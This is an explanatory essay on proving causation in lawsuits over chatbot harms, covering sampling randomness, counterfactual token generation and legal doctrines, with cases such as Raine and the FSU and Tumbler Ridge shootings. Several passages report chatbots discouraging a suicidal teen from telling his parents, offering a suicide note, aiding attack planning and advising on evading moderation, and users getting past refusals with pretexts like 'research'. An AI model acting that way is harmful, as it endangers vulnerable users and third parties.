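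*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that knowing the exact probabilities of outcomes under every action does not determine which outcome under one action pairs with which outcome under another. It also describes an exception, in which a hidden current pushes a boat off course. The boat's final position reveals the current's strength, so a computer can estimate where another heading would have taken the boat in the same current. This works because the steering and the current act as separate forces, and each changes the boat's position gradually. The method can fail when outcomes change abruptly, as they do when software picks one token instead of another, so it is probably little help with text.

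#### When the pairing does not matter

If the safer model's rate were 1%, sharing the random numbers would give 67% and independent draws would give 99%. The man would be above 50% on this question either way. The lowest possible figure is the difference between the two rates divided by the actual rate, which is the formula epidemiologists use for the probability of causation. The pairing therefore matters only when careful development would have reduced the rate by half or less.

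Measuring the rates in this man's exact context can also help, because the 3% and 2% might be averages over many different conversations about painkillers. If an expert with the full log finds that the actual model gives the harmful response in that context 40% of the time, and the safer model 1% of the time, the probability is at least 97.5%.

The pairing also matters less for a claim about a pattern of responses. In the earlier example, a model that endorses a delusion in 30% of its responses usually does so 130 to 170 times in 500 independent responses, while a careful model with a 20% rate usually does so about 80 to 120 times. The careful model would therefore almost certainly have endorsed the delusion less often, however the draws are paired. The ranges may overlap if early responses influence later ones.

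### Replaying the same random numbers

Several groups of computer scientists have developed ways to ask what a model would have written if something had been different but the random draws had stayed the same. Most of them use a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. For every possible token, the software draws a separate random number, called noise, from a particular distribution. It adds the noise to the natural logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Each token still comes up exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, and an expert can save the noise and use it again with another model.

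The table applies this to the 3% and 2% models, treating a whole response as a single choice.

| Response | Noise | Total for the actual model | Total for the safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.0 | ln 0.03 + 4.0 = 0.49 | ln 0.02 + 4.0 = 0.09 |
| Safe | 0.3 | ln 0.97 + 0.3 = 0.27 | ln 0.98 + 0.3 = 0.28 |

With this noise, only the actual model gives the harmful response. If the noise for the harmful response had been 5.0, both models would have given it. Across all the noise values that make the actual model give the harmful response, the safer model also gives it two-thirds of the time (the first row of the earlier table).

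Oberst and Sontag chose the method because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to the original outcome's. When there are only two possible outcomes, this rules out cases in which the safer model errs and the actual one does not, so the answer has to be 33%.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied the method to text by saving the state of the random number generator at every token. In one example, a model had written a story about a Captain Lyra, who loses everything in pursuit of treasure. They changed her name to Maeve and had the model continue from there. With fresh random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. When the model reused the saved ones, the next sentence was identical and the one after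 it began the same way, but the story ended happily, with Maeve reunited with a lost love. A small change can therefore affect the later text even when the random numbers are the same. For a response hundreds of tokens long, sharing the random numbers will probably give the injured man a figure between 33% and 98%.

A lawsuit usually concerns what a different model would have written. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate that text. The method works backwards from existing text to random numbers that could have produced it, so the original random numbers need not have been saved. In one test, the researchers edited an older model, GPT2-XL, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris, and generated what the edited model would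 have written with the same random numbers. Only 54.6% of the new sentences put it in Rome, and unrelated details also changed. An expert could apply the method to a logged harmful response and a repaired model, and report how often the repair would have worked.

#### Does this settle the pairing?

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of sampling produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. They prove that Gumbel noise is the only choice if the software picks tokens by adding independent noise to each score and taking the highest total. But they assume the software works this way partly because researchers have long used the same assumption to describe human choices.

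According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the assumption describes the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. If a company used that sampler and logged the random numbers, an expert could feed the same numbers to a safer model. But we would still have to assume that the safer model would have received those numbers that night. On a busy server, they may depend on the exact time of the request and on what the software generated beforehand. An engineer could also replace the sampler with another that leaves every probability unchanged, and it would be odd if the company's liability depended on that choice.

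Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we don't need to hold the random noise fixed. In his view, we can't infer anything from what a model wrote about what it would have written in response to a different prompt, so the way to find out is to send it the new prompt. He argues that holding the noise fixed biases the result toward text that resembles the original, which suits only some purposes. He leaves changes to the model itself for later work, but the same reasoning would give the injured man 98%.

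In court, this bias would favor the company. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that fixing the noise in this way always makes the originally chosen token more likely in the counterfactual. In the painkiller case, it raises the safer model's probability of error from 2% to 67%. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of students' writing, uses recovered noise to adjust how closely the new text resembles the old. A court using this method would need a reason to choose one setting over another.

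A worse problem with independent draws is that they can count a fault as a cause even when it made no difference. Suppose the careful model would also have erred 3% of the time. An independent draw from it would still have had a 97% chance of not injuring the man, so the fault would count as a cause. Even a careful model that erred 10% of the time would have had a 90% chance of not injuring him. Using this method means blaming the fault for the man's bad luck, which is the mistake that tortious-aspect causation is supposed to prevent.

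When the two rates are the only evidence, a court should therefore probably use the 33%. The method behind it is a convention, but it sensibly gives zero when the fault made no difference, and it never gives more than the rates can prove. The claimant has the burden of proof and can try to improve on the figure with better evidence, such as rates measured in the exact context.

Shared random numbers have a less controversial use in measuring the rates themselves. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that running two models on the same numbers could reduce the samples needed to compare them by up to 75%, because both models get the same luck. They point out that sharing the numbers changes only how the outputs are paired, not each model's probabilities. If the 3% and 2% models each made a single choice, an expert would need about 1,600 shared runs to estimate the gap between their rates as precisely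 as with 7,800 separate runs.

### Raising the chance of a harm and causing it

There may be no fact about what the safer model would have written to this man. So far we have assumed that there is one, and that the difficulty is finding it out. But if no one tosses a coin, it isn't obvious that there is a fact about which way it would have landed, and the same may be true of the model's response.

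Höfler distinguishes a deterministic view of causation, in which unobserved factors account for all the variation in outcomes, from a probabilistic view, in which some of the variation is truly random. He thinks the distinction rarely matters in medicine, where so much is unknown that effects look random anyway. The distinction is harder to ignore with chatbots, because engineers deliberately add randomness to the responses and can calculate how much.

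Someone who thinks there is no fact about the undrawn response could say that the fault caused the harm if it raised the chance of that harm and the harm then occurred. The rule is attractive because the court would not have to pair the draws, and because it fits a common reason for calling the developer careless, that it exposed users to a higher risk. Some American judges come close to this rule when the accident is exactly the kind whose risk made the conduct careless.

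But the rule is too generous to claimants. All 300 people who received the harmful response could recover damages, although a careful developer's model would have given it to 200 people. They could all recover even if the fault had raised the rate only from 2.9% to 3%. A fault can also raise the chance of a harm without causing it. Suppose the log shows that the bad advice came word for word from a web page, and that both models would have retrieved and quoted that page for this user. The careless design made bad advice more likely in general, but it did not contribute to this man's injury.

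A strict but-for test has the opposite weakness when the draws really are random. Each of the 300 must prove that the safer model would not have harmed them, even though nothing may have determined whether it would, and if courts use the 33% figure, all of them lose. Yet the fault did add harm, because in every row of the table of 10,000 users, the actual model gives exactly 100 more harmful responses than the safer one. The pairing affects who gets hurt, but not how many more people do. A court that awarded each of the 300 a third of their losses would make the developer pay for about 100 injuries without identifying the victims. That seems the fairest result when the evidence consists only of rates, but it departs from the ordinary rule that a claimant recovers everything or nothing.

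### Five probable links can make an improbable chain

Fault is one of the five links in the chain from response to injury. If a juror is 85% sure of each link and the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.85⁵, or 44%. The man can therefore prove every link individually even though his case as a whole is probably wrong. Legal theorists call this the conjunction problem, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known statement of it in 1977.

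One response is that the links are rarely independent. A complete log supports several of them at once, and a claimant who lies about the response may also lie about acting on it. If the juror is 85% sure of each link but doesn't know how they are related, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 25% to 85%. Dependence between the links reduces the problem in many cases but does not remove it.

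Cohen himself concluded that legal proof does not follow the ordinary mathematics of probability. Kevin Clermont, a law professor, reaches a similar result with fuzzy logic, which rates a chain of reasoning as highly as its weakest step. That would put the man's case at 85%. The objection is that only 44% of such claimants would be right, so if 100 of them sued and all won, about 56 of the verdicts would be mistaken.

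Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue instead that jurors compare whole explanations and choose the more plausible one. Edward Cheng has put this idea in mathematical form, requiring the claimant's story to be more probable than each of the defendant's rival stories separately. In the example, the most likely rivals are those in which exactly one link fails, such as the man never having acted on the advice. Each has a probability of about 8%, so the man's story is more than five times as probable as any of them. Comparing stories is probably closer to how jurors think than multiplying probabilities is. But it disadvantages a company with several moderately good answers, because the company cannot add their probabilities together.

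Requiring the whole chain to exceed 50% would also cause problems. The claimant would need to prove each of the five links to about 87%, and if lawyers split one link into two, the figure would rise to about 89% even though the evidence was the same. Most theorists want to avoid a result that depends on how the law happens to count its elements. An investigator who only wants to know what happened doesn't face this problem and should multiply the links' probabilities, taking account of how the links depend on each other.

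Neither the weakest-link approach nor the usual practice of testing each element separately helps a claimant with one link below 50%. If the experts agree on rates of 3% and 2%, and the court holds the luck fixed, the man can prove the other four links beyond any doubt and still lose on the developer's fault.

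## When the injured person or a third party acted on the response

Most injuries blamed on chatbots happened when someone acted after reading a response, for example by taking two painkillers together or attacking strangers. Even if the claimant can trace the response to the developer's fault, the developer can argue that the person's decision to act was the real cause of the injury.

Lawyers call the decision to act on the response an intervening act. The response is often still a factual cause, because both it and the decision can have been necessary to the injury, so the dispute is about legal cause. Some intervening acts are so independent of the defendant's conduct that courts treat them as superseding causes, which end the defendant's liability.

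### When a later act excuses the company

California jurors first decide whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. If it was, the company can still avoid liability by proving that a third party's act was a superseding cause. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the company must prove that the act came after its own conduct, that a reasonable person would consider the act highly unusual or extraordinary, that it had no reason to expect the act, and that the harm differed in kind and degree from any harm it should have expected.

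Claimants rely on a principle in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. If the defendant's conduct was careless because someone might act in a certain way, that act is no defense, even if it is a crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the lock on an apartment building broken cannot use a burglar's crime as a defense, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. Similarly, if a developer should have trained its model not to encourage suicidal users, a user's suicide does not excuse the developer.

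But the principle applies only if the defendant had a duty to guard against the act. A passer-by who notices the broken lock is not liable for the burglary, even if it was easy to foresee. Companies therefore put much of their effort into arguing that they had no duty.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's independent act. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals decision, a defendant can be liable for a suicide if their negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. They are not liable for negligence if the person understood the act and could have held back, because the suicide is then an intervening act. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable in either situation.

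Publishers and broadcasters have usually won lawsuits over what people did after seeing or hearing their material. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. It held that his death was not reasonably foreseeable and that the First Amendment protected the music. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled for the companies behind games, a film and websites that a 14-year-old school shooter had used. But a radio station lost in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), after teenagers racing to find its disc jockey and win a prize forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court found that the contest had invited this kind of reckless driving.

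Harm is much easier to foresee when ChatGPT responds to a user who has just written that he is suicidal than it was for Osbourne's record company, which sold everyone the same songs and knew nothing about the listener. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI counts as knowing what a user writes in a chat.

### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

In its November 2025 answer to the parents of Adam Raine, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had written that he repeatedly asked people for help and they ignored him.

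In the filing, OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of the product, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a repost of an NBC News report. OpenAI's terms forbid anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company adds that Adam failed to heed warnings, that others failed to respond to obvious signs of distress, and that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before its release.

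These points concern different parts of the claim. The earlier illness suggests that Adam might have died even without ChatGPT. The testing suggests that OpenAI was careful. The misuse could be a superseding cause or a reason to reduce the damages. The warnings are probably the company's best evidence against the failure-to-warn claim, because his parents have to explain why another referral would have changed what Adam did when more than 100 had not.

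Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that OpenAI ignores the worst of the conversation. He says that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, and that in Adam's last hours it gave him a "pep talk" and offered to write a suicide note. The parents also cite their own counts, in which Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times (Fortune, 2025). Some of those mentions may come from the crisis referrals that OpenAI cites in its favor, so neither total is very informative unless someone reads the messages.

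On misuse, the parents say that Adam easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions. Misuse generally excuses a company from product liability only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that it did. The parents also allege that OpenAI instructed the model in its guidelines to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. If that is true, the disguise worked because of the design the parents are complaining about.

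The parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time* that this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The new theory might also help them under *Tate*, but only if they prove that OpenAI intended to cause serious distress, and deliberately relaxing a safeguard is probably not enough to show that.

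OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected chats without context. It filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. No court has ruled on causation in the coordinated California cases. The parties in *Garcia* settled before a jury could consider whether the boy's own act broke the chain of causation.

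### Two shootings

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on guns, ammunition, and the time and place that would allow the most victims (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. A company spokesman replied, in a statement quoted by PBS, that ChatGPT had given factual responses available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged any crime.

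In September, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. American law generally does not require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) made an exception in California for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, but therapists are trained to assess patients and each sees only a few dozen.

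A duty to report users to the police would also catch many harmless people. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is planning an attack, and that software detects 90% of the planners while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. The software would flag about 810 planners and 900,000 other people.

Joshi alleges in her complaint, quoted by News From The States, that Ikner's conversations as a whole "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning imminent harm. Her other allegation, that ChatGPT helped him plan, seems legally stronger to me because it does not depend on a duty to warn.

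The law treats making a danger worse differently from failing to rescue someone, and a chatbot can decline to answer without anyone calling the police. The plaintiff would still have to show that Ikner could not have planned the same attack using a web search.

In October a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December.

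OpenAI makes a similar argument about a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. It denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). But it is harder for OpenAI to claim it didn't know of a risk here. It had flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and its employees discussed calling the police but decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. The plaintiffs would still need to show that a report to the police would have prevented an attack eight months later.

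OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Refusals alone cannot show that the safeguards worked, because a model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests still complies with about 37 for every 1,800 it refuses. OpenAI also says that she complained about its new model, wrote that she would switch to another AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. If she did switch, an investigator would need the other tool's logs too. The federal judge, Jacqueline Corley, has ruled that most of the chat excerpts can be public, but she has not ruled on what caused the attack.

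### Three hard cases

#### The user had already decided

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she will end her life that night, asks for help with a farewell letter, and dies. The company argues that she would have died anyway. If that is true, the response fails the but-for test. However, a decision to end one's life often does not last. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from taking their lives at the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. A response that kept the woman from calling someone could therefore have been a cause. Her family would still need evidence that a better response would have made a difference, because the people in Seiden's study were physically stopped, not just given a hotline number.

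The transcript can show whether the user's plan came before the disputed response and whether it changed afterwards. It matters a great deal if she hesitated, for example by asking whether to tell her sister, and the chatbot advised her not to.

#### The user steered the model around its refusals

OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) describes Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, England, who got past ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming his questions were for research. The entry states that the safeguards' failure "directly contributed to his death", but an AI wrote the entry, and this claim is not a coroner's finding.

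A developer should expect a one-line excuse like this and test for it. A user who spends hours on elaborate tricks is harder to foresee, and the user's persistence also weakens the link between the developer's fault and the injury. Suppose attempts are independent, and each gets past the actual model 5% of the time and a carefully built one 1% of the time. The last column uses the formula for the lowest possible probability of causation.

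| Attempts the user would make | Gets past the actual model | Gets past the careful model | Minimum probability that the careful model would have stopped a user who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 62% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 87% | 13% |

An investigator should count the attempts at a workaround in the transcript and check who suggested it, because a company can hardly blame a user for a workaround that its own model supplied. IT之家 cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

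#### The user misread a correct answer

The man with bromism may have read accurate chemistry about cleaning products and applied it to his food. The response would then be a factual cause of his poisoning, because he would not have swallowed bromide without it. But he may be unable to show that the response was at fault. He would have to argue that the wording misled ordinary readers, or that a careful response would have included a question about why he wanted the information.

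An expert could test the wording by showing the response to 100 people and asking what they would do next. If 30 of them would eat bromide, the response was dangerously unclear, but if only one would, the mistake was mostly the man's. His next message could matter even more, because if he wrote that he would start cooking with bromide and the chatbot did not object, he could blame its failure to correct him even if its first answer was good.

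#### What a transcript cannot show

People role-play with chatbots, test them and lie to them, so a question asked for a novel can look identical to one that uses a novel as a pretext. During a three-hour gap between messages, the user might have slept or quarreled with a friend. OpenAI cites Adam Raine's message that people ignored his cries for help, but the transcript proves only that he wrote it. His family and his phone records might confirm or contradict what he said.

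Under *Tate*, a negligence claim over suicide depends on whether the person could control the impulse. A transcript is particularly weak evidence of this, because a calm, well-organized message does not prove self-control. A psychiatrist would need medical records and accounts from people who saw the person that week.

### Dividing the fault

A later act that does not excuse the company can still reduce what it pays. Under comparative fault, jurors assign each responsible person a percentage of the fault, and the court reduces the damages by the claimant's percentage. These percentages divide responsibility among people whose conduct contributed to the injury, so a finding that the company is 30% at fault does not mean there is a 30% probability that it caused the harm.

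Suppose the man who took the painkillers lost $400,000 in medical bills and wages, and the jury values his pain at $600,000. In a negligence case, it assigns 30% of the fault to him, 50% to the developer and 20% to a pharmacist who has no money. California law lets him collect 70% of the financial loss from the developer, or $280,000, because the developer must cover the pharmacist's share. For the pain, the developer owes only its own 50%, or $300,000. If the jury had assigned him 60% of the fault, he could still have recovered damages in California, reduced by that percentage. In Florida, a claimant who is more than half at fault generally recovers nothing for negligence.

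Jurors compare a child, even a 16-year-old, with a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, not with an adult. In a California suit over a crime, they can also assign a share of the fault to the criminal. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), over an assault at a bar, the jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim.

### Whom mock jurors blame

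In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how people divide fault when generative AI is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented incidents: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

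Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both accidents, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI at least once. When they could no longer do so, they often did not shift the AI's share to the company. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. In the second round, that participant raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

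Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). That figure includes people who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Without them, it falls to 26 of 95 (27%).

The weight-loss accident is the closest to the medical suits. A user passed an AI-written diet plan to a friend with kidney problems, who ignored the advice to see a doctor. In the second round, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the friend, enough to bar a negligence claim in Florida. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote the story so that the company did not contribute to the harm, which makes the result a weak guide to cases where a company's chatbot gave dangerous advice.

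In a third round, some participants learned of a threshold rule, under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payout, and saw the effect on a calculator. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned of rules without one. One person cut the victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

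Participants read short summaries and did not deliberate or hear from lawyers. The user and the victim were also different people in every summary. In most chatbot suits they are the same person, so any fault shifted from the AI to that person would reduce the claimant's damages.

### California's law on "autonomous" AI

Since January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section expressly allows other defenses, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remain available.

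The law therefore prevents a company from blaming an autonomous AI, but it doesn't make causation any easier to prove. It would not affect most of OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, because that answer blames Adam and the people around him. The law also doesn't require jurors to add the AI's share of the blame to the company's.

Random sampling makes it harder to separate the forbidden defense from evidence about causation. A company would probably be offering the forbidden defense if it argued that the response was bad luck and that nobody chose the words. But its expert might testify that a careful developer's model would have given the same harmful response 2% of the time, compared with 3% for the actual model. The law allows that testimony because it is evidence about causation.

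## Rules that ease or shift the burden of proof

The man who took two painkillers together on a chatbot's advice can prove almost every part of his claim and still lose. He has the burden of proving that he probably would not have been injured if the developer had been careful, and he cannot do that if careful development would only have cut the rate of the harmful response from 3% to 2%. Courts faced similar gaps in proof in older cases about drugs, asbestos and drownings, and sometimes lightened the claimant's burden or moved it to the defendant.

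The table lists the main rules. Unlike the penalties for spoliation, they can apply even if nobody broke a duty to keep evidence. The last column shows whether each rule helps with random responses, lost versions or missing logs.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the court accepts | How the company can answer | Gap it can fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-link rule | Fault that raised the risk of a harm that then happened | The fault caused the harm | Show that the harm would have happened anyway | Randomness |
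| Heeding presumption | A missing or inadequate warning | The user would have followed a proper one | Show that this user ignored warnings | None of the three |
| Reversed burden | Fault that also deprived the claimant of proof | The fault caused the harm | Prove that it did not | Missing logs, possibly lost versions |
| Market-share liability | Identical products from makers nobody can tell apart | Each maker owes damages in proportion to its sales | Prove that it did not supply this product | Unknown developer only |
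| *Fairchild* rule (England) | Several wrongdoers and one harmful agent | Adding to the risk is enough | Show that a different agent may be responsible | Unknown developer only |
| Loss of chance | Fault that worsened the claimant's odds | The lost chance is itself an injury | Show that the odds barely changed | Randomness, for reduced damages |

### When the fault is clear but its effect is not

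*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) raised almost the same problem as the 3% and 2% models. A Navy hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the recommended maximum, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband had evidence that Danocrine caused the disease, but the correct dose might also have caused it. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that regulators limit doses because larger ones are more dangerous. If conduct is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and "a mishap of that very sort did happen" (quoted in Ramakrishnan), jurors may conclude that the carelessness caused it, and the defendant can then offer evidence that it did not.

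Under this rule, the man could reach the jury even if the rates implied only a 33% probability of causation. The company would then have to run tests to show that a careful model would still have erred 2% of the time, so that up to two-thirds of the injured users might have received the same advice anyway. If the company has deleted the weights, the missing evidence weakens its case rather than the claimant's.

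The rule can be too generous, because even a tiny increase in risk seems to trigger it. A court could reasonably limit it to large increases, such as the doubled dose in *Zuchowicz*. Calabresi applied Connecticut law, so California judges do not have to follow him.

Ramakrishnan finds a milder version of this attitude throughout negligence law. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which he cites, many courts demand less proof of causation when the defendant's fault is obvious, particularly from a claimant who has made every reasonable effort to find evidence. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court made the shipping company pay full damages. Juries often return one verdict without separate answers on fault and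 causation, which makes this leniency easier. A family that asked for the logs promptly and proposed a fair re-run would be best placed to benefit from this leniency.

A claimant who blames a missing warning has to prove how the user would have reacted to it. Many American courts presume that the user would have followed an adequate warning, a rule called the heeding presumption. The company can rebut this with evidence about the particular user. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI might point to ChatGPT's repeated crisis referrals. The presumption would be more useful to Mathias Habib's father, who says his son would not have used ChatGPT had he known of the risk. But he may not be able to rely on it in California. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a case about the suicide of a man taking the antidepressant Zoloft, a federal judge declined to apply it under California law.

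### When the fault also removed the evidence

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. The motel had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that state law required in place of one, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the motel, which had to show that its fault was not a cause of the deaths. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's own fault had left the family without proof.

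A missing log is similar, but only if the company was at fault for not having it. If a company may lawfully delete a conversation after 30 days, it can argue that any carelessness was in its testing, not in the deletion. *Acting with AI* proposes a standard of care for AI agents that includes "forensic logging". If courts extended that duty to chatbots, a developer that kept no adequate log would be in much the same position as a motel without a lifeguard.

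The argument is weaker if the user deleted the conversation. Later California decisions also require a substantial probability that the fault was a cause before the burden shifts, so a claimant with only his own account might not meet that requirement.

Courts have sometimes made defendants explain an injury because only they could. Mengersen and colleagues cite *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from surgery with an unexplained injury and the California Supreme Court required the surgical team to account for it. A company that runs its own model also knows far more than the person it injured. But unlike Ybarra, who was unconscious, a chatbot user can read the response and take a screenshot.

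### When nobody knows whose product it was

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women. Some of their daughters developed a rare cancer many years later and could not find out which of about 200 companies had made the pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

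Market-share liability helps when the plaintiff can't identify the developer, but not when only the model version is unknown. In *Sindell*, every company had sold the same dangerous drug, so the plaintiffs knew the pills were harmful whoever had made them. Someone who used ChatGPT in an unknown week knows whom to sue but not whether the version in use that week was defective, and dividing the damages among companies would not settle that question.

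Usage is a poor guide for dividing damages among versions of a model, because a version's share of users can differ from its share of the harm. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, 20% used a version that quadrupled the risk of a breakdown, and 160 people had one. If the company paid each of those 160 people 20% of their losses, it would pay for the equivalent of 32 breakdowns, although the harmful version caused 60. The probability of causation for someone whose version is unknown, which was 37.5% in that example, would be a more accurate share to pay.

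Market-share liability might help someone injured by an open-weight model that an unidentified website was running. But a court might well refuse to apply it, because models from different developers are not interchangeable the way DES pills were.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, faced a related problem in two cases about dust and asbestos. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), a worker blamed his skin disease on brick dust that stayed on him after work because his employer provided no showers. The court held the employer liable for materially increasing the risk, although nobody could prove that a shower would have prevented the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with mesothelioma had breathed asbestos at several jobs and could not show which employer's fibers had caused the cancer. The court decided that each employer who had carelessly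 added to the risk could be liable.

That reasoning will not help most chatbot claimants, because of *Wilsher v Essex Health Authority* (1988). A premature baby went almost blind after hospital staff gave him too much oxygen, but several of his other conditions could also have caused it. The House of Lords refused to make the hospital disprove causation. A user whose delusions could have come from a chatbot, a drug or a lack of sleep is in the same position. *Fairchild* fits better if two companies' chatbots both encouraged the same delusion and nobody can tell which one caused the injury.

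California's asbestos cases may be more useful to people who allege a harmful pattern of responses. Under *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), a worker with cancer can prove causation by showing that exposure to a company's product was, to a reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor contributing to the total dose of asbestos and therefore to the risk of cancer. The worker does not have to identify the fibers that started the cancer. A user whose delusion was endorsed 150 times could argue by analogy that they should not have to identify the decisive endorsement. But scientists had already established that asbestos causes lung cancer, and there is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

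### Damages for a lost chance

Some courts treat a lost chance as an injury in itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the family of a cancer patient to recover for the chance of survival he lost when a doctor failed to diagnose him. The court calculated damages by multiplying the full value of the loss by the drop in the chance of a good outcome. The House of Lords rejected this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a late diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The Massachusetts formula would have given him 17% of full damages. A California appeals court also rejected loss of chance in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

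The Florida pastor who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care has a claim of this kind, although he would need a court that accepts the theory. The theory addresses randomness directly because the claimant only has to prove how much the odds changed.

But the formula works badly for rare events. In the painkiller example, the developer's fault cut the chance of a safe response from 98% to 97%. That one-point drop would give the man $10,000 for a $1 million injury. If all 300 people who received the harmful response were injured and recovered damages on this basis, the developer would pay the full value of only three injuries, although its fault caused 100 of them.

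The better calculation starts from the people who were hurt. As before, each of them receives a third of their losses, or about $333,000 for the man. The same correction applies to late diagnosis. Using Gregg's figures, 58 of 100 patients would not be cured even with a prompt diagnosis, and 75 would not be cured after a late one. The delay therefore accounts for 17 of the 75 bad outcomes, or 23%, not 17%.

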